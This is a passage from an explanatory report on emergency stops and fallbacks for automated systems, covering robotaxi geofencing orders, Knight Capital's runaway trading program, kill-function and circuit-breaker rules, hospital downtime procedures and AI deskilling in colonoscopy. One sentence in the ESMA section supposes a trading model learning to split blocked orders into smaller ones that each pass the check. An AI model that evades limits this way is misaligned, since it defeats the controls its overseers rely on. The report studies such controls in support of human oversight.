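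Under the draft, a fire chief who forgot to release a street would have closed it to robotaxis indefinitely, which would inconvenience passengers but endanger few people. Under the adopted rule, driverless cars will return to a fire that is still burning if the chief forgets to extend the order. Officials can reduce this risk by setting a longer duration, but the adopted text has no procedure for ending an order early, so the street may stay closed longer than necessary. A reminder to the dispatcher 15 minutes before an order expires would be a simple precaution.

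Cities also need to prepare before a blackout happens. After an official gives notice of wanting to use geofencing messages, a company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to supply the necessary information.

The DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit after a violation, but whether it does depends on the circumstances. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, warns that federal vehicle regulation may pre-empt some of the design requirements, including the voice link. If a court agreed, officials would still have the phone line and the geofencing message, which are duties on the company and need no equipment in the car.

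For problems that last longer than an emergency, the DMV can limit the number of cars in an area, or the hours, roads or weather in which they drive. It can also require a test driver or support staff in the car. It may act immediately if there is an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once satisfied, which gives the process a written but loose exit criterion.

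### The first months under the new rules

The first difficult night after the law took effect came three days later, on 4 July 2026, when a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge drew large crowds and several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes afterwards. CBS News reports that shuttle buses were stuck in the same congestion, that some of the robotaxis reportedly ran out of battery, and that tow trucks took hours to get through. A photograph in KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* shows Waymo cars in a car park near the show. According to the caption, more than 30 of them got stuck there and blocked the car park for hours.

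The flat batteries show that waiting works as a fallback only for a limited time. A stopped robotaxi keeps its sensors and computers running, which drains the battery until the car can't move even if someone answers its request for help. A parked car should have a minimum charge at which it drives to a depot or requests a tow, while a tow truck can still reach it.

Better preparation might have helped more than an emergency order. City officials knew the date and place months ahead, and a crowd leaving a fireworks show is hardly a sudden, unexpected occurrence. If the city had given notice on 1 July that it wanted to use geofencing messages, Waymo would have had until mid-August to supply the details.

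Local politicians asked for stronger tools. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted the state about the cars' part in the traffic jam. *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) covers a proposal by a member of the city's Board of Supervisors to fine companies whose cars get in the way of emergency crews. A fine may persuade a company to hire more staff, but it is imposed only after an emergency crew has been delayed.

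Waymo had meanwhile voluntarily suspended freeway trips in May, after its cars drove badly through construction zones, and kept them suspended until it had updated the software. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reports that the update was meant to improve how the cars handle construction and emergency road closures, and that Waymo planned to resume freeway trips at the end of July. This is a better emergency mode than a full stop because the company withdrew the cars from the roads where they had failed and kept the service running elsewhere.

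In October 2026, the city barred Waymo and Zoox robotaxis from much of the northern waterfront and all of the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, during Fleet Week, a naval festival with an air show. The main restriction applied from 10:00 to 18:00 on three days, but ordinary taxis could still enter. According to KQED, the city commonly uses geofences for other large events, but this was the first for Fleet Week, and officials based it on the lessons of 4 July.

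The Fleet Week geofence was a planned traffic measure by the transport agency, and the coverage doesn't describe it as an emergency order under the new law. News reports from the first three months don't appear to describe any such order. Emergency crews may have used the power without publicity, since closing one street for an hour seldom makes the news. The geofence was also an easier test than an emergency order would be, because the companies knew the boundaries in advance and could keep their cars outside. In an emergency, the cars are already in the area and may be carrying passengers.

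## Kill switches and market halts in automated trading

A faulty trading program can do serious damage in less than two minutes, the time a robotaxi company in California has to send its fleet an emergency order. Financial regulators had binding rules for stopping such programs years before lawmakers proposed kill-switch laws for the most capable AI models. The rules apply to both fixed programs and learned models. The failure that best shows why they exist, at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012, involved conventional software, not AI.

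### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its program SMARS split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was due to start a new scheme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code for it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, investigated what went wrong. Knight accepted the resulting settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), without admitting or denying the findings.

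The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. The function originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still stopped. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight SMARS servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

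Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the setting started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with a long position (shares it owned) of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a short position (shares it had sold without owning and would have to buy later) of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost over $460 million.

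The warnings had begun at 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once the market was open, the technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the reused setting, so those servers started running Power Peg too. Restoring an earlier version is a common remedy for a bad update, and the Yokkaichi chemical plant planned to rely on it for its learned controller, but at Knight the earlier version contained the fault. If the team had first disconnected SMARS from the market, a wrong guess about the cause would have done no further damage.

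### A limit that triggered nothing

Knight lacked the entry criterion, one of the four elements of an emergency mode. The unwanted positions built up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but nothing happened when the account exceeded that limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. According to the SEC, technology staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market".

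Operator authority was probably also unclear, since Knight had no procedures for such incidents, but the order doesn't describe anyone refusing a request to disconnect. Knight never entered an emergency mode, so the exit criterion and the service floor never applied.

An automatic limit would have stopped SMARS quickly. The long and short positions add up to $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes. At that pace, the account passed its $2 million limit within the first second. That limit would be too tight for the whole firm, but even a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped SMARS after about 40 seconds, with a loss of around $7 million if the loss grew in proportion to the positions.

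An even simpler check would have compared the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it, but Knight had no such control. It did automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

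### Blocking orders before they reach the market

Knight was already subject to a binding rule on such errors. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. They must have controls that reject two kinds of order:

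- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a pre-set credit or capital threshold
- orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they look like duplicates.

These financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer trading through the broker's connection cannot raise its own limit. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the rule covers orders generated by people and by computers. If any electronic system helps execute an order, the checks must also be automated. A firm that replaces a fixed program with a learned model therefore has the same duties.

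The rule doesn't mention a kill switch. Its controls work more like the safety trip in a chemical plant, because they don't depend on anyone knowing why the trading system has gone wrong.

Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's experience shows that such a review can achieve little. Staff listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing the drafting error. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

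Similar weaknesses persist. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of the 2026 oversight report by the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that set thresholds at unreasonable levels or exempted certain types of order from the checks. Others had no adequate procedure to ensure that temporary limit increases ended, which amounts to break-glass access without a time limit. FINRA recommends resetting the limits automatically and regularly testing whether the controls block orders that cross the threshold.

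### The European kill function

EU law requires similar checks before an order leaves the firm, as well as a kill function. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The article doesn't define "immediately" in seconds. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some and leave the rest.

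A firm with several trading systems can combine switches with procedures instead of having one button for all of them, according to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's financial markets supervisor. A single decision must still be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset. The firm's compliance staff must have access to the kill function themselves or be in contact at all times with someone who does. Each firm writes its own policy on when to use the kill function.

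The kill function is one of several ways to stop orders in the EU. A companion regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), gives the exchange its powers.

| Who or what acts | What it stops | When |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits on price, value, volume and number of messages | Orders that break a limit | Before they enter the market |
| Execution throttle | A trading system that keeps repeating a strategy | After a set number of repeats; it stays off until a designated employee re-enables it |
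| The firm's staff, using the kill function | Any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders | Immediately after the decision |
| The exchange | A member's unexecuted orders | If the member asks because it cannot delete them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension |

The throttle latches, like the fuel trip at the heating plant, and would probably have caught Power Peg.

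Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average pace, unwanted positions would grow by about $12 million in that time. If a person then took five minutes to decide, the positions would grow by another $740 million. The automatic limits and the throttle therefore have to be the first defence against a runaway program. The kill function is more useful in ambiguous cases, such as when an algorithm stays within every limit but trades in a way that nobody at the firm can explain.

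Every year, firms must test, without affecting live trading, that their controls, including the kill function, can handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. They must also test their business continuity plans annually. A program stuck in a loop can send far more than twice the usual peak, so a cautious firm would test the kill function at a higher volume. Otherwise, cancellations might queue behind the orders they are meant to cancel, much as a surge in requests from Waymo's cars slowed its emergency hotline. The exchange can also cancel a firm's orders, which is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on the firm's systems.

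### Open positions after a stop

Cancelling orders prevents further trades but does not undo those already made. When SMARS stopped, Knight still had its $6.65 billion of positions. It would have lost another $66.5 million for each further 1% that the shares it owned fell and those it had sold short rose. Its orders had also distorted the market. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%, and such prices may well move back once the orders stop. Similarly, a chemical column can keep heating up after its steam valve has closed.

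Cancelling all orders can increase a firm's risk. Suppose a model buys $50 million of shares and places orders to sell futures on the same market, so that a gain on the futures would offset a fall in the shares. If an operator cancels all orders after the purchase but before the futures orders are filled, a 2% fall in the shares costs the firm $1 million with no offsetting gain. This is one reason it matters that a firm can cancel only selected orders.

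The European Commission requires continuity plans to include other ways of managing outstanding orders and positions, and firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. The safe state for a trading firm is therefore a set of positions that it has enough capital to hold and someone can sell off gradually. Knight's capital was badly strained after the incident. A plan that ends with activating the kill switch does not specify who may trade by hand afterwards, or on which system.

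Neither Article 12 nor Rule 15c3-5 requires a minimum level of service. Customers can usually send their orders through another broker, so a full stop is much easier to accept in trading than in a heating plant or a hospital.

### Halting the whole market

One firm's kill switch is little help when thousands of investors are selling at once. *Market-wide circuit breakers* suspend trading in all US-listed shares when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls too far below the previous day's close. They do not depend on AI. The SEC gives the thresholds and times, shown here in New York time with an invented previous close of 5,000.

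| Level | Fall | Index value | From 9:30 until just before 15:25 | From 15:25 to the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 2 | 13% | 4,350 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 3 | 20% | 4,000 | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

The market normally closes at 16:00, so the 15:25 limit presumably keeps a halt from running into the close. Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. So if the index moves back and forth across the 7% line, trading doesn't stop again until the fall reaches 13%. This prevents repeated switching without needing hysteresis.

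The exit criterion is mainly elapsed time, with a minimum of 15 minutes according to NYSE's *MWCB FAQ*. The exchange where a share is listed then holds a reopening auction, which gathers buy and sell orders and sets one price for them. Nasdaq, for example, resumes trading in a share listed elsewhere only after the listing exchange has reopened it, according to the CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020). Some shares can therefore stay closed longer than others.

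Trading can resume even if the index has not recovered. The SEC (2011) calls the breakers a "speed bump" that gives buyers and sellers time to react but does not stop the market from settling at a lower price. No minimum level of trading has to continue during a halt, which is tolerable because most people can wait 15 minutes to sell a share.

### March 2020 and the magnet effect

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, circuit breakers had halted trading on only one day, 27 October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. Level 1 halts followed on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. *Can Circuit Breakers Calm a Market Panic?* (Barhat, 2020) quotes NYSE's president, Stacey Cunningham, as saying the halt was "working as it's designed to function". The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy cites NYSE's finding that on three of the four days the market stabilised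 near a 7% loss for most of the rest of the day. On 16 March it stayed near that level only until noon, and the index closed about 12% down.

Circuit breakers may have a *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell before a halt locks them in and so help trigger the halt. If so, the entry criterion makes the emergency worse. The best-known case is China's market-wide breaker, introduced in January 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market reopened after the first halt and hit the second threshold within minutes. The authorities suspended the scheme that day, its fourth in operation. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six between Levels 1 and 2 in the United States.

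The American evidence is less clear. The Golub Center observes that the price falls in March 2020 were large and appeared to accelerate towards the threshold. This is weak evidence of a magnet effect, because any fall that reaches 7% within a day must be steep. On the first three days, the market also fell sharply at the open, so traders had little time to watch it approach the threshold.

The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), an industry group, examined detailed trade and quote data from the four days. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what a magnet effect would produce. On average, selling pressure eased and returns stabilised after trading resumed. The WFE's members operate such breakers and have an interest in the result, but its data are more direct evidence about the magnet effect than the shape of the fall is.

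*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares how stocks behaved around four market halts. It finds that immediately after reopening, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, but trading volume rose and investors bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. On balance, the halts seem to have helped, with little sign of a strong magnet effect at 7%. However, all four occurred within ten days during the same crisis, and none was triggered at the 13% or 20% level, where traders would have more reason to fear being unable to trade for the rest of the day.

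The crisis also exposed gaps in the rules. On 16 March, the day of the third halt, NYSE filed a proposal to change how trading resumes after a Level 3 halt, the most severe kind (SEC, 2020). The exchanges were thus revising this procedure when they might have needed it at any moment. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a position paper from the trading firm Optiver, supports the breakers but points out that no coordinated rules apply outside regular trading hours. It calls for the share and futures markets to coordinate their halts before the open as well, when the pressure behind the first three halts built up.

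Exchanges now have to analyze each market-wide halt more quickly. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and FINRA, appeared a year after the halts it examined. The rules that made the breakers permanent in 2022 require the exchanges to give the SEC an analysis within six months of any halt. The exchanges must also review the mechanism after a 5% fall, even if it doesn't lead to a halt.

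### What supervisors expect of AI

European supervisors have so far applied the existing controls to AI. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published in February as non-binding guidance, acknowledges that the trading rules do not specifically address AI. The EU AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, though its list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. ESMA wants national supervisors to check how firms consider AI in their yearly self-assessments. It also holds firms responsible for explaining how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

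Under the guidance, retraining a learned model or changing the kill switch's logic is a reason to consider testing again. ESMA is also concerned that small recalibrations that each seem harmless could together change the model's behaviour without anyone having tested the result. A firm could address this by comparing each new version with the last fully tested one, not just the previous one.

ESMA distinguishes two kinds of limit. A *hard block* stops an order, and traders cannot override it without a thorough review of the limit, even if a colleague consents. A *soft block* has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may dismiss the warning. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. A soft block does little in a fully automated system unless its warning reaches a person who has time to respond.

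Some firms use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software turns into orders, often with no human involvement. ESMA expects firms to account for the risks of such signals when setting their limits. It also warns against splitting a blocked order into smaller ones that each pass the check. A model rewarded for completing orders might learn to do this without anyone intending it. Firms must therefore check the running total of child orders as well as each one separately, which ESMA says should prevent loops. Power Peg lost this running-total check when Knight moved its counter.

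A firm that buys its trading algorithm from a supplier remains responsible for what the algorithm does. According to ESMA, the firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. When the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the firm can still block the orders if they have to pass through a control that the firm operates.

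## Hospitals that lose their software

A hospital has to keep treating its patients when its software fails, whereas a trading firm can cancel its orders and wait because its customers can trade elsewhere. Most hospital emergency procedures concern electronic health records and ordinary computers, not AI. The evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, where researchers measured how well doctors worked on days without their AI assistant.

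### Break-glass access to patient records

Hospital software normally lets doctors and nurses open only the records they need for their work. This protects privacy, but an unconscious patient's drug allergy may appear only in a psychiatric file that the emergency doctor has no right to open.

The security rule of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency" (45 CFR 164.312, as quoted by LAMMICO, an insurer of doctors). These procedures are mandatory, whereas encryption under the same standard is "addressable", which means that an organisation may use a reasonable alternative. The University at Buffalo has a written policy for this requirement alone, the *Emergency Access Procedure Policy (UBIT HIPAA)*.

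The wording covers two emergencies. In the first, the record system works but its access rules block a clinician, who needs break-glass access. In the second, nobody can open the record, for example because a disaster has cut the power, and the hospital needs downtime procedures.

The law doesn't prescribe a particular screen or button. In a typical system, the clinician tries to open the record, sees a warning, enters their password again and selects a reason. The record opens without anyone else's approval. The system logs who opened it, when, for which patient and the stated reason. A privacy officer later checks whether the clinician was treating that patient. *HIPAA Emergency Access Procedure* (Henry, 2026), a compliance firm's guide, adds that the policy should say how the hospital withdraws the access once the crisis is over.

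Requiring approval first would prevent more misuse, but the patient might die while the doctor waits. Break-glass access accepts some misuse in return for speed and relies on later review to deter it. That review works only if emergency access is rare. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), by Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg, found that staff using a Norwegian hospital record system took the emergency route far too often for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and the stated reasons so uninformative, that nobody could realistically audit it for misuse.

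Suppose staff at a hospital use break-the-glass access 2,000 times a month, and four of those uses are improper. At five minutes each, reviewing every use takes 167 hours, about one person's working month. If the privacy office checks a random 5% instead, it has a 19% chance of finding at least one of the four. If staff used the access 100 times a month, the office could review every use in a little over eight hours.

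Reducing unnecessary break-glass access would help more than adding reviewers. If night-shift radiographers use it every evening because the software doesn't have the rota, the hospital should correct their normal access. Reviewers can then concentrate on unusual cases, such as an employee who opens a colleague's file.

### Moving to paper

Hospitals call a period without their record system *downtime*. In a typical plan, the IT department reports the failure and the senior administrator on duty declares downtime for the hospital. Nurses can start writing on paper before that, because a patient's next dose may be due before the announcement. Plans differ, but the main steps usually look like this:

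| Work | During downtime | Before normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | Nurses record doses on paper; pharmacists check orders by hand | Staff enter every dose given and every order changed |
| Laboratory tests | Staff send paper requests; the laboratory phones urgent results | The laboratory matches each result to the right patient |
| Past records | Staff read a recent copy on designated computers or on paper | IT staff confirm that the live record is complete |
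| Scans | Doctors view images at the scanner | Technicians send the images to the archive |
| Planned operations | Surgeons postpone those that can wait | Managers confirm that the systems and staff can cope |

The service floor consists of emergency treatment, intensive care, births and operations already under way. United States law requires part of it. The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act obliges hospitals with an emergency department to examine anyone who asks for treatment and to stabilise those in danger, even when the computers are down.

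A hospital can ask ambulance crews to go elsewhere, which is called *diversion*. It might divert only suspected strokes, for instance, if its doctors can't view brain scans. Diversion moves work to other hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff et al., 2023) studied two emergency departments near a hospital group that had its computers locked by criminals in 2021. In the four weeks after the attack began, ambulance arrivals at the two departments rose 35%, from 1,741 to 2,354. The number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled, from 158 to 360. Diversion works even less well if the neighbouring hospitals have lost the same software.

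The length of the outage determines how much paper and staff a plan needs. The 2016 edition of a US federal safety guide recommended that each ward keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours. After a successful cyberattack, downtime lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on hospital outages. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, advised them in 2023 to prepare for four weeks or more without critical technology. Some work can't be done on paper. A doctor told Fortune (2024) that during one cyberattack, staff wrote their notes by hand, but cardiologists couldn't review electrocardiograms.

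The most dangerous moment may come when the software returns. Suppose a nurse gives a dose at 14:00 and notes it on paper. The software restarts at 15:00 and shows the dose as overdue, so a nurse on the next shift gives it again. A ward therefore should not stop using paper just because the server works again. Staff first have to enter allergies, current medicines and doses given, and a second person should check the entries. They can scan older notes later. Each ward can go back to the software when its own entries are complete, as long as the pharmacy knows which wards are still on paper.

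### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that protects Windows computers from attacks. Computers that installed the update crashed, and staff had to repair each one by hand. No AI was involved, but as with the stalled robotaxis, a single fault hit a huge number of machines at once.

According to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), some hospitals noticed little or no effect that day, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Some hospitals were also affected indirectly because local emergency call centres had failed.

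*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the outage from outside the hospitals. The researchers already ran a system that scanned hospitals' internet connections for signs of ransomware, and they had data for 2,232 US hospitals, mostly users of the Epic record system. One scan counted how many of a hospital's internet addresses answered every three hours. The researchers recorded a disruption when the count differed from its average over the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations. The other scan tested the interface that apps use to request patient data every two and a half hours.

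They found disruptions at 759 hospitals, or 34%. The address scan alone identified 460 of these, the interface scan alone 206, and both scans 93. Four researchers then examined 1,098 services that had stopped responding. They classified 239 as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring, access to medical scans and staff portals for patient records. Another 169 supported hospital operations and 58 supported research. More than half of the services were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

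Tully and colleagues report that 321 services (58.1%) recovered within six hours and that 43 (7.8%) were down for more than 48 hours. These percentages fit a total of 553, the number of hospitals with a disruption in the address scan, so the figures probably refer to hospitals. In the interface scan, the median downtime was 5.1 hours. Eight hours of paper forms would have covered the typical hospital that day but not those that took longest to recover.

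CrowdStrike rejected the analysis as "junk science" in a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The company objected that the researchers had not checked with the hospitals whether the affected systems ran Windows, had CrowdStrike installed or were really down. It also apologised again for the outage.

CrowdStrike has an interest in a lower count, but the objection is partly right. Tully and colleagues acknowledge that they had no confirmation from the hospitals, where a record system may have kept working internally while its outside connection was down. The interface failures are unlikely to be a coincidence, since there were about 6 a day in the two weeks before the outage, 128 on the day itself and about 10 a day afterwards. The published results include no such comparison for the address scan,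 which identified most of the 759 hospitals. If the counts followed a bell curve, about 2% of hospitals would fall at least two standard deviations below their average by chance in any single scan. The researchers may also have missed failures, because their method does not easily detect cloud services or systems behind firewalls.

The study has no data on patients, so its 34% figure measures how widely connections failed but not how well hospitals worked without their software. When a fetal monitoring service went silent, a nurse may have switched to a bedside display within a minute, or nobody may have noticed a baby in distress.

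### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software always works in advisory-only mode here. It marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

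Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how this rate changes when doctors who use AI have to work without it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off by date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre while doctors got used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

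| | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | After AI, on days with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were 31% lower than before its introduction. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas more often than on days without it but less often than before its introduction, although the latter difference could be due to chance. If the fall is real, trials that compare AI days with non-AI days overstate the benefit, because using AI has already lowered doctors' performance without it.

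### Other explanations for the fall

The researchers did not randomise the before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the heavier workload may have caused the fall. The count may exaggerate the extra work because it includes diagnostic examinations but not the screening that stopped. Patients from the waiting lists may also have differed from earlier patients in ways the adjustment missed.

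Much of the fall came from a few doctors. The rate for the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates also fell furthest at centres where they had started high, as one would expect if those centres' earlier results had been unusually good by luck. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying. Doctors continued to find about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations.

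Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less focused without it. The cause matters for an emergency plan because a doctor who has lost a skill needs retraining, while one who has got used to waiting for AI markings may only need a reminder and regular practice without the software.

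### Later studies

A Norwegian trial found no such fall (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory result.

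| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. The trial was large enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely. For experienced doctors, the odds after removal were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before, whereas the Polish estimate was 31% lower. The evidence for inexperienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

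The doctors in the Norwegian study had stopped using AI altogether, while those in the Polish study kept alternating between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. A three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues counts against this explanation. Doctors there also used AI for only some examinations, yet the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that their detection without it did not decline and that those with high detection rates improved. However, the research team included developers of the software, and ordinary learning over three years could hide a small loss.

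*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Budzyń and two co-authors have since described that study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

None of these studies tested a sudden handover from AI to human. The doctors could see whether the AI was on, they had no alarm to answer within minutes, and they controlled the camera throughout. An operator at the Yokkaichi chemical plant would have to resume a task that the AI had been doing alone. Her skills may well fade more than a doctor's, but the colonoscopy results can't show by how much.

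### Planning for the loss of an AI tool

An AI tool can fail while the rest of the hospital's software still works, in which case nobody declares downtime. The fallback then depends on what the tool did. For example, a tool may read brain scans and move suspected strokes to the top of the radiologist's list. When it stops, the list returns to order of arrival, and an urgent scan may wait behind ten routine ones. The hospital needs someone to sort the list by hand, and doctors who suspect a stroke should phone the radiologist.

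A tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can fail without warning staff, as the alarm software in Ohio did in 2003. The hospital could have the tool send a test alert every hour and, if one doesn't arrive, return to checking temperature, pulse and blood pressure at fixed times.

When a note-writing tool fails, doctors mainly lose time. If the tool saves a doctor three minutes per patient and she sees 20 patients a day, she needs an extra hour without it. With 20-minute appointments, the clinic has to cancel three or let her finish late. While she still remembers the visits, she also needs to check any notes the tool had not finished when it failed.

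In *JAMA* in November 2024, Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh advised hospitals to give named staff the authority and written instructions to switch off a malfunctioning AI system at any hour. They also wanted procedures for work that has come to depend on AI, similar to those hospitals use when their record systems are down. In a 2025 letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The letter has the same title as the study it discusses, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The plan for a water utility also includes drills without AI.

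Other guidance hardly addresses the loss of AI tools. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on AI in hospitals. It has seven elements, including governance, data security and staff training, but working without the tool isn't one of them. The US health department proposed in January 2025 that hospitals have written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours, but that deadline doesn't determine who sorts the scans in the meantime. None of these documents specifies how long a ward may run without its AI warnings or how well staff must perform without the tool.

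A hospital that wants to set such a minimum needs enough data to tell whether its doctors meet it. A doctor whose true detection rate is 28% will score between about 19% and 37% in most samples of 100 examinations, which is too wide a range to reliably detect a fall of six points. With 1,000 examinations, the range narrows to about 25% to 31%. Most hospitals would therefore have to pool their doctors' results and include enough days with the AI turned off to detect a decline before an outage.

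## Legal duties to keep an AI system stoppable

Few of the emergency modes described so far exist because of a law about AI. Three recent texts address infrastructure owners and operators that use AI: the EU AI Act of 2024, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, and guidance that nine security agencies published in December 2025. The EU's duties are the strictest but don't apply until December 2027. Montana requires only a written policy, and the guidance is voluntary.

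Unlike rules for single sectors, none of the three sets time limits for an override. California, for example, gives robotaxi companies 30 seconds to answer an emergency official, and EU trading firms must have monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act targets the most capable models, not the plants that use them.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

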